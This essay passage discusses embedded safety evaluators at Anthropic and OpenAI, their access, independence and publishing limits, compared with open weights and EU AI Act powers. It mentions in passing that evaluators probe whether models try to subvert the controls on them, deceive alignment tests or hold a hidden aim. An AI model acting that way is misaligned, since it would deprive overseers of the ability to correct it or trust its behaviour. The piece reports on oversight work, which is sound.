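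Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less reassuring than CrowdStrike or CAISI, which had reasons to find fault with the models they examined. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, so Accenture has a reason not to find fault. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

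OpenAI announced its first arrangements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

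These terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

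Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four groups good choices but says the arrangement does not meet the pledge. Under the terms he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which can help prevent a weak audit from looking thorough.

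| | Published weights | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may look | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo |
| What they see | The released model, and its data and code if fully open | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected models, training data and records, and staff OpenAI has approved |
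| Who controls what they publish | They do | METR, with limited redactions | Apollo, with redactions and rules on what staff tell it |
| Whether a stranger can repeat the work | Yes | No | No |

Unlike people who download a model, embedded evaluators can examine versions that are never released, read logs, and check a company's claims about its monitoring against its practice. They might also confirm that the model in use is the one the company tested. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research saying it is hard to ensure that results are informative much beyond the settings tested. More access lets evaluators test more settings, but it does not give them a reliable way to find a hidden aim.

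Public weights give critics more independence, because nobody can take them back from a critic who already has a copy. An evaluator working inside a company needs that company's consent to stay. Even METR's staff, who took no money from OpenAI, considered how their words might affect future access. Because evaluators who depend on access have a reason to be gentle, their negative findings are more convincing than their reassuring ones.

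For people who distrust the companies, an examiner's credibility depends on whether someone else can check its work. Anyone can rerun a test on GLM-5.3, but the public has to take METR's word about records it cannot see. Still, being able to repeat a test is worth less if nobody does, and a named examiner with a duty to report at least solves the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone waits for someone else to do the work.

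Embedded evaluators also need an invitation from the developer. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, whom Kahn cites, compares the Hugging Face inquiry to a plane crash investigation limited by the manufacturer, and Kahn calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission part of this power. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code, whether or not the developer has published the weights.
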